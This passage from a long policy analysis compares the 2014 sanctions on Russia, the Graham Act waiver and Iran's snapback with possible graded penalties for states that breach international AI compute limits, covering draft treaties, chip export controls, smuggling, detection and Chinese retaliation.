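Congress meanwhile tried to increase the pressure. The Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia and Iran Act passed the House by 262 votes to 159 and the Senate by 86 to 11. The White House had backed it on 28 July in the Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026), and Trump signed it on 18 September. The act required sanctions on Russian officials, state banks and oil tankers, and tariffs of up to 100 percent on goods from the largest buyers of Russian oil and gas.

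As introduced, the U.S. Senate's *Lindsey O. Graham Sanctioning Russia Act of 2026* (2026) set an unusually clear condition for relief. Russia would have to sign a peace agreement that a free Ukrainian government accepted, and stop fighting. Congress would then have at least 30 days to object. But the bill let the president waive almost any measure by certifying that the waiver was in the national interest.

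Trump waived the Graham Act sanctions on 16 October, two days before the main measures were due to begin. His order set the new tariffs and waived them at the same time, according to PortNews' *Trump waives new US Russia sanctions, delaying shadow-fleet vessel review* (2026). The waiver has no expiry date (Raufoglu, *Trump Waives Graham Act Sanctions On Russia Before They Take Effect*, 2026). Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky called the decision unfortunate at a time when Russia was attacking his country's power supply.

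The White House replied that enforcing the sanctions would impede peace talks and that Trump could still use them at any time. Officials in 2014 had given a similar reason for keeping harsher measures in reserve, and it is fair in principle. Cassidy Levy Kent's *Trump Administration Waives Graham Act Sanctions And Tariffs Targeting Russia* (2026) confirms that the waived measures had never taken effect and that the older sanctions remained in force, so the waiver gave Russia no relief from existing sanctions. But the waiver did not state what would bring the new sanctions back, so Russia could not know which step would trigger them. It had also seen the US government support them in July and set them aside in October.

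The Graham Act has little bearing on the 2014 limits. According to Legal 500's *Graham Act Codifies Russia Sanctions, But Presidential Waiver Defers Most Risk* (2026), it wrote the newer Russia programme into law, while CAATSA had protected the 2014 sanctions since 2017. Formosa Deportiva's *Trump signs order waiving Graham Act sanctions on Russia* reports that Trump also waived the clause that kept the newer programme in place. If that is right, he could again unblock Sberbank or Rosneft without Congress, but CAATSA would still slow the removal of their lending limits.

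The EU moved in the opposite direction on 16 November, when it froze the assets of another 12 people and 101 companies and organisations, including nearly 50 Russian banks and other financial firms. The new listings come under its separate rules on asset freezes, so they add to the 2014 limits without changing them.

| Decision in 2026 | Effect on the 2014 sectoral sanctions |
|---|---|
| EU extends its economic sanctions to 31 July 2027 (June) | Keeps the European version in force |
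| OFAC licenses Russian diesel sales until 7 April 2027 (9 October) | Exempts diesel deals and leaves the maturity limits unchanged |
| Trump waives the Graham act's measures (16 October) | None |
| EU freezes the assets of 101 entities and 12 people (16 November) | None, though a frozen company faces much wider bans |

### Was relief ever a credible offer?

Europe's offer to lift the sanctions was fairly credible in 2015 and 2016. The condition for lifting them was written down, they would expire unless every government agreed to renew them, and several governments were eager to trade with Russia again. If Russia had carried out the whole Minsk agreement, it is hard to imagine all 28 governments voting to keep the sanctions. Russia never did, so nobody can be sure. The offer gave almost no incentive to a Russia willing to take only some of the steps.

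The American offer of relief was weaker. Obama could have lifted the limits quickly, but in 2015 and 2016 Russia had to consider what his successor might do. After CAATSA passed in 2017, the president needed Congress to at least acquiesce, and Congress had its own complaint about Russian interference in the 2016 election. Once Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, relief depended on ending a far larger war.

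A promise of relief also had to persuade lenders. A bank considering a five-year loan to VTB would have asked whether the limits might return before VTB repaid it. Because OFAC could easily reimpose a limit, its threats were more believable, but relief was worth less to anyone who needed long-term money. Mondaq makes the same point about relief in 2026, which a later president could cancel if it rested only on waivers.

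Promises of sanctions relief have been more credible in smaller, more specific exchanges. Rusal got sanctions lifted by changing its owners' shareholdings. Mondaq describes a deal in which Belarus freed 25 political prisoners in return for sanctions relief for a state chemicals company and a trading firm. The American envoy who arranged that deal reportedly has Trump's approval to try the same approach with Russia. Each side in such a deal can see within days whether the other has delivered, but freeing prisoners is a much smaller concession than giving up territory.

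## What would a graded response to a partial breach of AI limits look like?

No binding international limit on AI compute or training appears to have been in force in late 2026. Researchers have drafted several possible agreements, and some mention sanctions but give little detail on how severe they should be, which should come first or what would end them. The 2014 sanctions on Russia suggest one approach. Members of an agreement could stop selling new chips and lending new money to the companies responsible for a breach, leave most existing equipment running, and set out in advance what would end the restrictions.

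### What governments had agreed by November 2026

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, had agreed mainly to talk. In September 2026 Trump and Xi Jinping set up a forum to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and promised to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes almost identical announcements from both governments, although the American government calls the technology "super intelligence" and the Chinese government calls it AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the next exchange was due by November.

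Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two countries also expected to share ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported. None of this limits how much compute either country may use.

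The White House accord of 29 September 2026 does not limit compute either. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that six technology companies had agreed to internal controls and an outside auditor. The accord is voluntary and covers companies rather than states. The EU's AI Act is binding and uses a compute threshold, but a developer that crosses it faces extra duties rather than a ban.

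A binding limit also looked unlikely in the near future. In Shenzhen, Trump told other leaders, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

### What the draft agreements provide for

Most drafts express their limits in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed draft. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros) and require approval and monitoring above 10²². Developers had already passed the higher limit by 2025. Training the Chinese model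 DeepSeek-R1, for example, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Owners would also have to submit to monitoring any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together were worth about $500,000 in 2025.

Under the procedure Scher and colleagues set out, an accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. If the explanation does not resolve the complaint, it can go to an Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China. The council can order an inspection of a suspected site, and the state must admit inspectors within 24 hours. If the council finds a violation, it may demand more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions", a term that covers sabotage, seizing chips and military attack.

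The draft is much less exact about sanctions. Outside emergencies, members should try measures such as trade restrictions, asset restrictions and visa bans before using force, but Scher and colleagues do not rank these measures or match them to particular breaches. A state that uses force must announce what would make it stop, and must stop once the members certify that the dangerous activity has ended. The draft sets no such conditions for sanctions, so a government facing a ban on chip sales would not know what it had to do to get the ban lifted.

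Two other provisions could make a measured response harder. Under the draft's definitions, anyone who trains above the limit without permission is assumed to be trying to build superintelligence, AI far smarter than humans at every mental task. Even a run slightly over the limit could therefore allow Protective Actions, although these must be proportionate. The council also needs consensus to act. If that includes finding a violation, the United States or China could block any finding against itself.

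The other drafts leave larger gaps. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) asks governments to enforce the cap with "appropriate measures" and to report suspected dangerous projects to the UN Security Council. He sets no penalty for breaching the duties he lists and leaves disputes to negotiation or other peaceful means.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) lists many penalties, but mostly for companies. A firm that secretly moved chipmaking parts could lose its supplies or face "coordinated international sanctions", and a chipmaker that exceeded its quota could lose its licence. The paper describes escalating penalties only for cloud providers, which rent out computing power. A provider that failed to check its customers could face fines, then a loss of access and even prosecution.

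The closest thing to a set of graded responses is in an appendix to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND. The appendix covers cases where the evidence is suspicious but inconclusive. Inspectors would first ask for clarification, then investigate the suspect site more closely, and then use more intrusive checks than the agreement normally allows. In an extreme case, they could demand that the accused switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation. The other members could also impose part of a penalty without conclusive proof, so that a state could not commit a serious violation through a series of ambiguous acts. Baker and colleagues do not specify the penalty.

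| Draft | Limit on training | Response to a breach | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP; monitoring above 10²² | More monitoring, loss of hardware, sanctions, force | Severity and order of sanctions, and how they end |
| Miotti | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP; regulation above 10²¹ | Negotiation; reports to the UN Security Council | Any penalty |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | None fixed; 10²⁵ FLOP mentioned as an example | Fines, lost licences, export bans, sanctions | Order of most penalties, and how sanctions end |
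| Baker and colleagues | None; the methods could check various rules | Closer checks, temporary shutdown, partial penalties | What the penalties are |

The gap extends beyond these four. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, including the three from 2025 in the table. It leaves out how violations should be punished, treating that as a job for an agreement's institutions. Three of the eight proposals include export controls on AI chips, but the paper classes these as a way to keep new chips under supervision, not as a response to a breach.

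### Why treaty designers favour graded answers

Some of the best evidence for starting with small penalties comes from communities that shared pastures, forests or water for generations without ruining them. The American political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied these communities in *Governing the Commons* (1990) and found that their penalties usually rose with the seriousness of the offence. In some Japanese villages, a guard who caught someone breaking the rules of the common land might demand a little money or sake. The village could shun or banish a persistent offender.

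Ostrom thought a small penalty was useful because it showed people that someone was watching. People kept to the rules as long as they believed their neighbours did too. A heavy fine on someone who had broken a rule once, in an emergency, could make that person resentful and less willing to cooperate.

Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite made a related argument in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), which describes enforcement as a pyramid. At the base, a regulator tries to persuade a company to obey. If the company resists, the regulator moves up to warnings and fines, and at the top it can take away the company's licence. It moves back down when the company cooperates. A regulator that can only close companies will rarely do so over a minor offence, and companies know this. The threat to block Russia's largest companies had the same weakness in 2014.

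The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes gave a different reason for restraint in *The New Sovereignty* (1995). They argued that states seldom break treaties through calculated cheating, and more often do so because the text is unclear, the government cannot control what happens on its territory, or it needs more time to comply. They recommended consultation and technical help, and thought sanctions too burdensome for routine use.

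AI limits would be easy to breach by honest mistake. Miotti sets a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, as do Scher and colleagues, but the two proposals count operations in different number formats, so the same training run could produce different totals. Al Ramiah and colleagues warn that a developer could evade a cap by splitting a large run into smaller ones. A company might also do this innocently if it believed the runs were separate projects.

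George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom objected to the Chayeses' view in a 1996 article in *International Organization*. They argued that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little of them. An agreement that requires a real sacrifice gives its members more reason to cheat, so it needs stronger enforcement. A limit on AI would probably require such a sacrifice, since governments expect the technology to bring wealth and military power.

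The objection is a good reason to put severe penalties at the top of the ladder and to start higher up for the worst breaches. It is a weaker argument against mild penalties for minor ones. A greater difficulty is that Ayres and Braithwaite's regulator has legal authority over the companies it regulates, whereas no one has such authority over the United States and China, so the members of an AI agreement would have to carry out each step themselves.

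### Iran and the all-or-nothing penalty

The Iran nuclear agreement of 2015 relied on a single heavy penalty. In return for limits on Iran's nuclear programme, the UN Security Council lifted most of its sanctions but kept a way to restore them, known as snapback. Any participating state could report a serious breach, and the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Britain or France could bring the sanctions back even if Russia and China objected.

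Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, a year after Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement. The first breaches were small. For example, Iran enriched uranium to about 4.5 percent, above the limit of 3.67 percent. It remained in the agreement and still admitted inspectors, so these were partial breaches.

European governments had no suitable UN penalty for Iran's partial breaches of the 2015 nuclear deal. The deal's snapback mechanism would have restored every UN sanction at once, and Iran had said in advance that it would treat this as grounds to stop keeping its own commitments. Britain, France and Germany held off using snapback for years, while Iran went on to enrich uranium to 60 percent, close to the level needed for weapons.

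The three governments triggered snapback on 28 August 2025, less than two months before the clause was due to expire. They offered a delay if Iran resumed talks, gave inspectors full access and accounted for its enriched uranium. They judged that Iran had not done enough, and the UN sanctions returned a month later, though Russia and China refused to recognise them. Israel and the United States had already bombed Iran's nuclear sites before the sanctions returned, as Scher and colleagues note.

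The snapback penalty was too large for a small breach, but the voting rule would be worth keeping. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, both council members have to agree before the council can call for sanctions. Under a snapback rule, they would have to agree to stop a penalty that would otherwise take effect. An AI agreement could apply this rule to mild restrictions as well as severe ones. To discourage false accusations, only a report from the inspectors, not a complaint from a rival, would start the process.

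### An illustrative ladder

The ladder in the table is an illustration, not taken from any of the drafts, and its periods are guesses. It assumes an agreement that sets the limits Scher and colleagues propose, a body of inspectors, and members who have promised in advance to apply the restrictions.

| Breach | First response | If the breach continues or recurs | What ends the response |
|---|---|---|---|
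| A company declares a cluster of 200 H100 chips 45 days late | Written questions, and extra inspections for a year | No new chips for the company for 90 days | A full declaration, and records that show no forbidden training |
| A state keeps inspectors out of a data centre for more than 24 hours | From day 3, no new chips for the owner | From day 14, no new long-term finance for the owner; from day 45, both bans cover the state's other large AI companies | Entry to the site, and an account of what the chips did in the meantime |
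| A company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the limit | Immediate shutdown of the cluster; no new chips or long-term finance for the company | From day 7, both bans cover the state's other large AI companies | Inspectors seal or delete the model, then find no violations for six months |

Blocking the companies and cutting off the state's supply of chipmaking machines would remain in reserve above these steps.

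The late declaration deserves a mild response only if the company used the chips for permitted work. In 45 days, 200 H100 chips running at half their rated speed could perform about 4 × 10²³ operations. That is below the level at which training is banned but far above the level at which it needs approval. If the records showed a large unapproved training run, the company would have committed a second, more serious breach.

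In the refused inspection case, the other members don't know what the data centre contains. Baker and colleagues point out that an agreement can make refusal to cooperate a violation in itself, so the members would not have to prove that the site had hidden a forbidden training run. Because the state might be protecting military secrets, Scher and colleagues would let it approve the inspectors, who could tell the council only what the council needed to know. If the state still refused, the bans would extend to other companies, because the owner may be unable to open the site without the government's permission.

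The response to the oversized run starts with a shutdown because there may not be time to ask questions first. A cluster of 10,000 H100 chips running at half speed could reach 10²⁴ operations in less than two and a half days, while the draft gives the accused state five days to reply. Baker and colleagues warn that a shutdown can be very expensive, so this one covers only the cluster that did the training. The response could be lighter if the company had made a small counting error and reported it. British officials applied the same principle to Standard Chartered.

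### How the features of 2014 would carry over

The ban on new chips corresponds to the ban on new long-term loans. Suppose a listed company runs 100,000 AI chips and has ordered another 50,000. It loses the order but keeps the chips it has, so the hospitals and shops that use its services can carry on. The Treasury did not restrict existing Russian bonds in 2014 for much the same reason. However, the company would have to shut down the cluster that broke the limit, since leaving it on would let the violation continue.

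Unlike a loan, a chip also has no repayment date. Russian companies had to find money when their old loans fell due, but a company with 100,000 chips can use them for years. Chips would be more like loans under what Al Ramiah and colleagues call offline licensing. Each chip could perform a fixed amount of computation before its owner needed a new licence, and an international authority could refuse to issue one.

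Licences of this kind would give the members something like OFAC's maturity limit. The members could cut the work each licence covered from a year's worth to 90 days' worth and then to 30, and the chips would run normally until the current licence was used up. But the system does not yet exist for AI. Al Ramiah and colleagues think a simple version could be ready fairly soon, but that a well-funded opponent might be able to tamper with it.

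The limit on finance would need less adapting to AI. Banks and investors in member states could lend to a listed company for up to 90 days but could not fund a new data centre, which takes years to pay for itself. Existing loans and ordinary payments would remain legal.

Like OFAC's, the restrictions would apply only to companies on a published list and firms at least half owned by them. But a company on the list could get around a ban on buying chips by renting them from one that was not. The ban would therefore have to cover large rentals too, and cloud providers would have to know who their customers were.

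The members would also need something to withhold. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips use. A few governments could therefore stop most deliveries.

But a state cannot lose access to chips it was never allowed to buy. The United States already restricts sales of advanced chips to China, which caused fresh friction around the Shenzhen summit, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. If those controls stayed in place, a ban on new American chips would change little for China. An agreement would first have to give members in good standing reliable access to chips, which the other members could then suspend after a breach.

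The ladder would differ from the 2014 sanctions most in its conditions for relief. Relief from those sanctions depended on the Minsk terms, which Russia could not meet alone. Each restriction in the ladder would end after a step that the state or company could take by itself, such as opening a site or declaring a cluster. The United States lifted its blocking sanctions on Rusal on terms of this kind.

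A restriction could also end automatically seven days after inspectors certified that its condition had been met, unless the whole council voted to extend it. No single member could then hold up relief to win some other concession.

A state might still clear out a data centre before letting the inspectors in, so the ladder also requires an account of what the chips did while the site was closed. Inspectors could compare this account with readings from power meters, which Baker and colleagues propose for checking how companies use their chips. If the readings had gaps, the members could resume chip deliveries to the owner's other sites but keep extra inspections at the one that had been closed.

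## Would such a response restrain a state that breaks AI limits?

A ban on new chips and new finance could hold back a state's AI industry over a year or two, but it could not stop the state from training a forbidden model on chips it already had. Such a ban suits breaches that take a long time to become dangerous, such as a late declaration or a small undeclared cluster. A large forbidden training run could finish before the ban had much affected the industry, and later compliance would not undo the training.

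### A forbidden run on existing chips

Suppose a state has 1.0 million AI chips and plans to add 0.5 million and retire 0.1 million over the next year, ending with 1.4 million. If other states stop selling it new chips, it ends the year with 0.9 million, 36 percent below its plan. But a forbidden training run that needs 0.1 million chips would use only a tenth of the state's stock when the ban begins. If the state kept retiring 0.1 million chips a year, its stock would take nine years to shrink to the number needed for that run.

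The table assumes that chips arrive and wear out at a steady rate and that the state has the same plan for the second year. The last column starts with the same run and shows how many chips the state would need to keep pace with the world's largest runs. It assumes that the compute used to train leading systems doubles about every six months, the growth rate given in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026).

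| Months after the ban | Planned stock | Stock under the ban | Shortfall | Chips needed to keep pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 million | 1.0 million | None | 0.1 million |
| 3 | 1.1 million | 0.975 million | 11% | 0.14 million |
| 6 | 1.2 million | 0.95 million | 21% | 0.2 million |
| 12 | 1.4 million | 0.9 million | 36% | 0.4 million |
| 24 | 1.8 million | 0.8 million | 56% | 1.6 million |

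The shortfall grows slowly, as it did for Russian borrowers in 2014. After three months the state still has 97.5 percent of its original chips. In that time, 100,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, running at half speed, could perform nearly 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is almost 400 times the ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP that two of the draft agreements set.

Defenders of gradual pressure could point to the last row, where after about a year and a half, a run that kept pace with the largest would need more chips than the state has left. The ban may also hurt more than the table suggests, because the missing chips would be the newest and most powerful. *AI chips*, a dataset from the research institute Epoch AI, shows that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months.

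But this argument assumes that other states keep training larger models. Under a working agreement they would have stopped, and the offender would only have to exceed a fixed limit, which it could easily do with its existing chips. A ban on new chips is therefore better at keeping a state behind its rivals than at keeping it under a limit.

A training run on 100,000 chips would be large but plausible. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* puts the number of processors used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at about 25,000, and cites estimates that a run could need millions by 2030. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that one Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia already has the computing power of about 81,000 H100s. Even at a quarter of its rated speed, that site could pass 10²⁴ operations in about 14 hours.

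### What US chip controls did to China

US export controls on China are the closest real test of cutting off a state's supply of new chips. The Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips in October 2022 and widened the controls a year later. Like the 2014 limits on lending, they stopped new supply and left existing stock alone. But the United States did not impose them in response to a broken agreement, and it set no clear conditions for lifting them. They are useful evidence of how far a ban can reduce a state's compute, but not of whether it can make a state keep its promises.

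China has far less compute than the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022, about 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, counting the chips China makes itself. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, cannot fill the gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million chips in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, and Nvidia to produce the equivalent of 23 million H100s.

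Chinese developers still built competitive models. Two and a half years after the first chip controls, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that they would probably match American models that year. One explanation, from AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, is that success depends on how much compute a single project can use. American chips are spread among many companies, so China could catch up by concentrating its smaller stock. Similarly, the state in the example could make its ordinary cloud customers wait while the forbidden run went ahead. None of this shows how good Chinese models would have been without the controls.

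Smugglers also brought chips into China despite the controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 these chips equaled about 660,000 H100s, roughly a third of China's total, though the true figure could be from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If smugglers delivered 0.15 million chips to the state in the example, its stock would grow slightly during the year, to 1.05 million, and the shortfall would be 25 percent instead of 36.

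Renting was another way around the controls. Chinese companies could not buy the best American chips, but apparently they could legally use them in data centres abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers as sales to China fell. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's supply, including rented chips, at 2.8 million H100s, with a likely range of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

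The Commerce Department issued a rule against such rentals on 16 November 2026, four years after the first chip controls. It requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre that gives Chinese companies access to the computing power of more than about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reported that data centres already serving such customers must get a licence within 90 days or risk losing future supplies. A forbidden training run could finish within those 90 days.

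The new rule goes further than the 2014 sanctions because it can apply to chips that a data centre installed years ago. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the owner needs permission if it later starts renting them to Chinese companies above the threshold. The members of an AI agreement could use a similar rule to restrict a state's use of chips abroad, but the rule would not cover chips inside that state.

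A state that planned to break an AI agreement could also stockpile hardware first. Huawei bought or smuggled large amounts of foreign processors and memory in 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that chips built with what remained of that memory make up more than a quarter of its expected output for 2026. Russian banks' foreign assets similarly cushioned them against the sanctions.

### Why chips matter more than credit

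The largest owners of AI chips do not depend heavily on foreign lenders. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Most of them can pay for much of their construction out of profits, although Oracle relies more on debt. Developers such as OpenAI need more outside money, some of it foreign. SoftBank, a Japanese company, has invested tens of billions of dollars in OpenAI, but it bought shares, so a limit on loans alone would not have stopped it.

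China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. But Alibaba and Tencent have profitable businesses in shopping, games and advertising, and DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. China's state banks could also replace many foreign lenders, as Russia's did. The United States already used part of this financial pressure in January 2025, when the Treasury began to bar Americans from investing in Chinese firms that train the largest models.

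It is less clear how much Chinese developers borrow abroad, so the comparison is inexact. But several signs suggest that chips are scarcer than money. Smuggled servers may sell for one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price. Huawei's output depends mainly on how much fast memory for AI chips it can get. If it had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay near 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

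Yet a shortage of chips does not guarantee that a government will make concessions to get more. In January 2026 the United States began to allow some sales of Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind the best. By November about 600,000 of them were in Hong Kong, not yet cleared to enter mainland China. Beijing had restricted imports because it wanted its companies to use Chinese processors, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). A government that turns away foreign chips to help its own industry may not concede much to regain access to them.

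The H200 sales also divided American experts. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reported that officials hoped limited access would slow China's effort to make its own chips. Critics feared the chips would help China too much. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until at least 2028 or 2029.

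Both sides may be right, and an AI agreement would face the same problem. Every chip its members sold to a state while it complied would add to a stock that a later sales ban would not affect. Chips that stop working unless their licences are regularly renewed would ease this problem, if engineers could make them secure.

The pressure would also be uneven. The United States relies on Taiwanese factories, South Korean memory and Dutch machines, so those suppliers could in theory restrict it too. But all three depend on American protection, and Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in chip supply. China might refuse to sign an agreement whose main penalty would hurt it much more than the United States.

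### A trained model outlasts the penalty

Some breaches can be undone. Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium abroad after the 2015 nuclear agreement, and inspectors could weigh what remained. But a trained AI model is a file that its owner can copy in secret, so even if a state deletes it in front of inspectors, they cannot be sure that no copy exists.

The 2026 paper *Sovereign by necessity?* advises countries that depend on foreign AI to keep any weights they have lawfully obtained, along with the machines to run them, in case a supplier cuts off access. A state that expected penalties could plan in the same way, finishing its model before offering to comply.

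Suppose the state in the example trains for three months under a ban and then passes inspections for six months. It has missed nine months of deliveries, or 375,000 chips, and can start buying again. If it has hidden a copy of the model, it has accepted a delay in deliveries in exchange for a model it can keep. Russia could at least have given up its gains in the Donbas by withdrawing, however unlikely that was.

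Defenders of gradual pressure can reasonably reply that a chip shortage still limits what a state gains from a model, since serving millions of users takes many chips, and that the model loses commercial value as better ones appear. But neither point helps much if even a few copies of the model are dangerous, for example because they can help a few people design a weapon. The other members would have to stop such a model from being trained.

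### Seeing the breach in time

The members can respond only to a breach they know about, and chip smuggling shows how hard a breach can be to detect. Epoch AI's researchers assumed that investigators and journalists had found between 10 and 80 percent of diverted chips, with a middle estimate of 25 percent. Because nobody knows the true share, they used evidence from tax evasion and corporate fraud.

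A low chance of detection weakens any penalty, especially a mild one. Suppose a government expects a forbidden model to bring it $10 billion and thinks it has a 25 percent chance of being caught. If it weighs only expected costs and gains, a penalty must cost it more than $40 billion to deter it, because a quarter of $40 billion is $10 billion. A large training run may be much easier to find than a smuggled crate, but the members would still need either very good inspections or a very costly penalty.

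Outsiders can get some evidence from satellite images and trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling. But trade records appear after the goods have moved and do not show what anyone trained on the chips. The size of China's legal stock of chips is also uncertain, and staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat their figures as a lower bound.

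Evidence can also come from the finished model. In November 2026 researchers reported numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese models that suggested training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States does not let China buy. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China* described the finding as support for earlier claims by American officials. If the finding is correct, the method is useful for assigning blame, but these developers had already released their weights for anyone to download.

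Inspectors inside data centres would do better. Baker and colleagues describe six separate ways to check an agreement:

- security features inside AI chips
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

Members could start whistleblower programmes and interviews with little preparation, but the technical checks need years of work before inspectors could rely on them against a determined state. All six are designed for activity that uses thousands of chips for several months, but a very large cluster could break a low limit within a day.

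Ansari reaches a similar conclusion after reviewing 20 hardware mechanisms. Chips that reliably counted their own operations would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. Software can already tell AI training from other work with 95 percent accuracy, but only when nobody is trying to fool it. Power meters can show that a data centre is busy, but not whether it is training a model or simulating the climate.

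It is also hard to assign blame for a breach. American prosecutors have accused several employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of sending $2.5 billion worth of equipment to a front company that passed it on to China. Selling the chips in this equipment is legal inside China. Even if the accusation is true, it does not show that the Chinese government ordered the purchases. An agreement would therefore have to state when a government is responsible for what its companies do.

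The case for gradualism is strongest when the evidence is uncertain, because a reversible step does less harm if the accusation turns out to be false. A company can recover from a 30-day delay in its chip deliveries much more easily than from a destroyed data centre.

### China can answer in kind

Russia's ban on Western food did not interfere with the sanctions, but China can retaliate against the chip industry. In December 2024 it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which companies use in semiconductors and weapons. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that many observers saw the ban as a reply to new American chip controls.

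A larger confrontation followed in 2025. Lowenstein Sandler's *One-Year Suspension Of End-User Controls For Affiliates Of Listed Entities* (2025) explains that on 30 September the United States extended its export restrictions from listed companies to firms that they owned at least half of. OFAC had used the same ownership test against Russia. On 9 October China announced controls on rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets and electronics. Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025) reports that the controls covered technology in which Chinese materials made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value, and that Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff in reply.

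Trump and Xi then agreed on a truce. The United States suspended its ownership rule for a year, and China paused its October controls, as set out in Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025). China had helped to get the American rule suspended within six weeks of its publication. The minerals were probably not the only reason, since the truce also covered tariffs, but Russia's food ban never won anything comparable.

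China has been more cautious since. After the new American rule on rented chips in November 2026, it threatened countermeasures but extended the suspension of its ban on mineral exports to 27 January 2027. The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported that China had already extended the pause on its rare-earth controls to 10 January. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that reimposing the rare-earth controls would wreck a truce that China had worked hard to win.

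These short extensions let China renew the threat, so it too can escalate in steps. In a dispute over an AI agreement, each side could match the other's steps until both had used their harshest measures. Defenders of gradualism would answer that small steps invite small replies and leave time to talk. The agreement could also count retaliation against an authorised penalty as a new breach, although a state already in breach might not care. Mineral stockpiles and alternative suppliers would protect the members better than such a rule.

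### When the sanctioning states want the same technology

A state that trained a forbidden AI model could prompt others to do the same, whereas Russia's seizure of Crimea did not make Germany or the United States want to seize land. If the model were far beyond the limit, rival states might fear falling behind and start similar training runs. A ban that took a year to hurt the violator would give them little reason to wait.

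American chip policy shows how hard it is for even one government to be consistent. Officials barred the H200 for years, then allowed its sale with a 25 percent tariff and a cap on exports to China at half the quantity shipped to American customers. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, argued that controlled sales would strengthen American technology. Ten months later the government tightened the rules on rented chips. The Commerce Department announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written that rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets the announcement as a sign of disagreement within the government.

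Companies also decide for themselves whether to sell. On 17 November Nvidia announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping even the licensed chips to China (CBS News, *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*). Such caution can strengthen a restriction, as it did in 2014, but a council that reopened sales could not force Nvidia to ship.

Countries that host data centres, such as Malaysia and its neighbours, earn money from renting out chips and would lose customers under a strict rule. Under the November rule, countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, but punishing a helpful third country could divide the members further.

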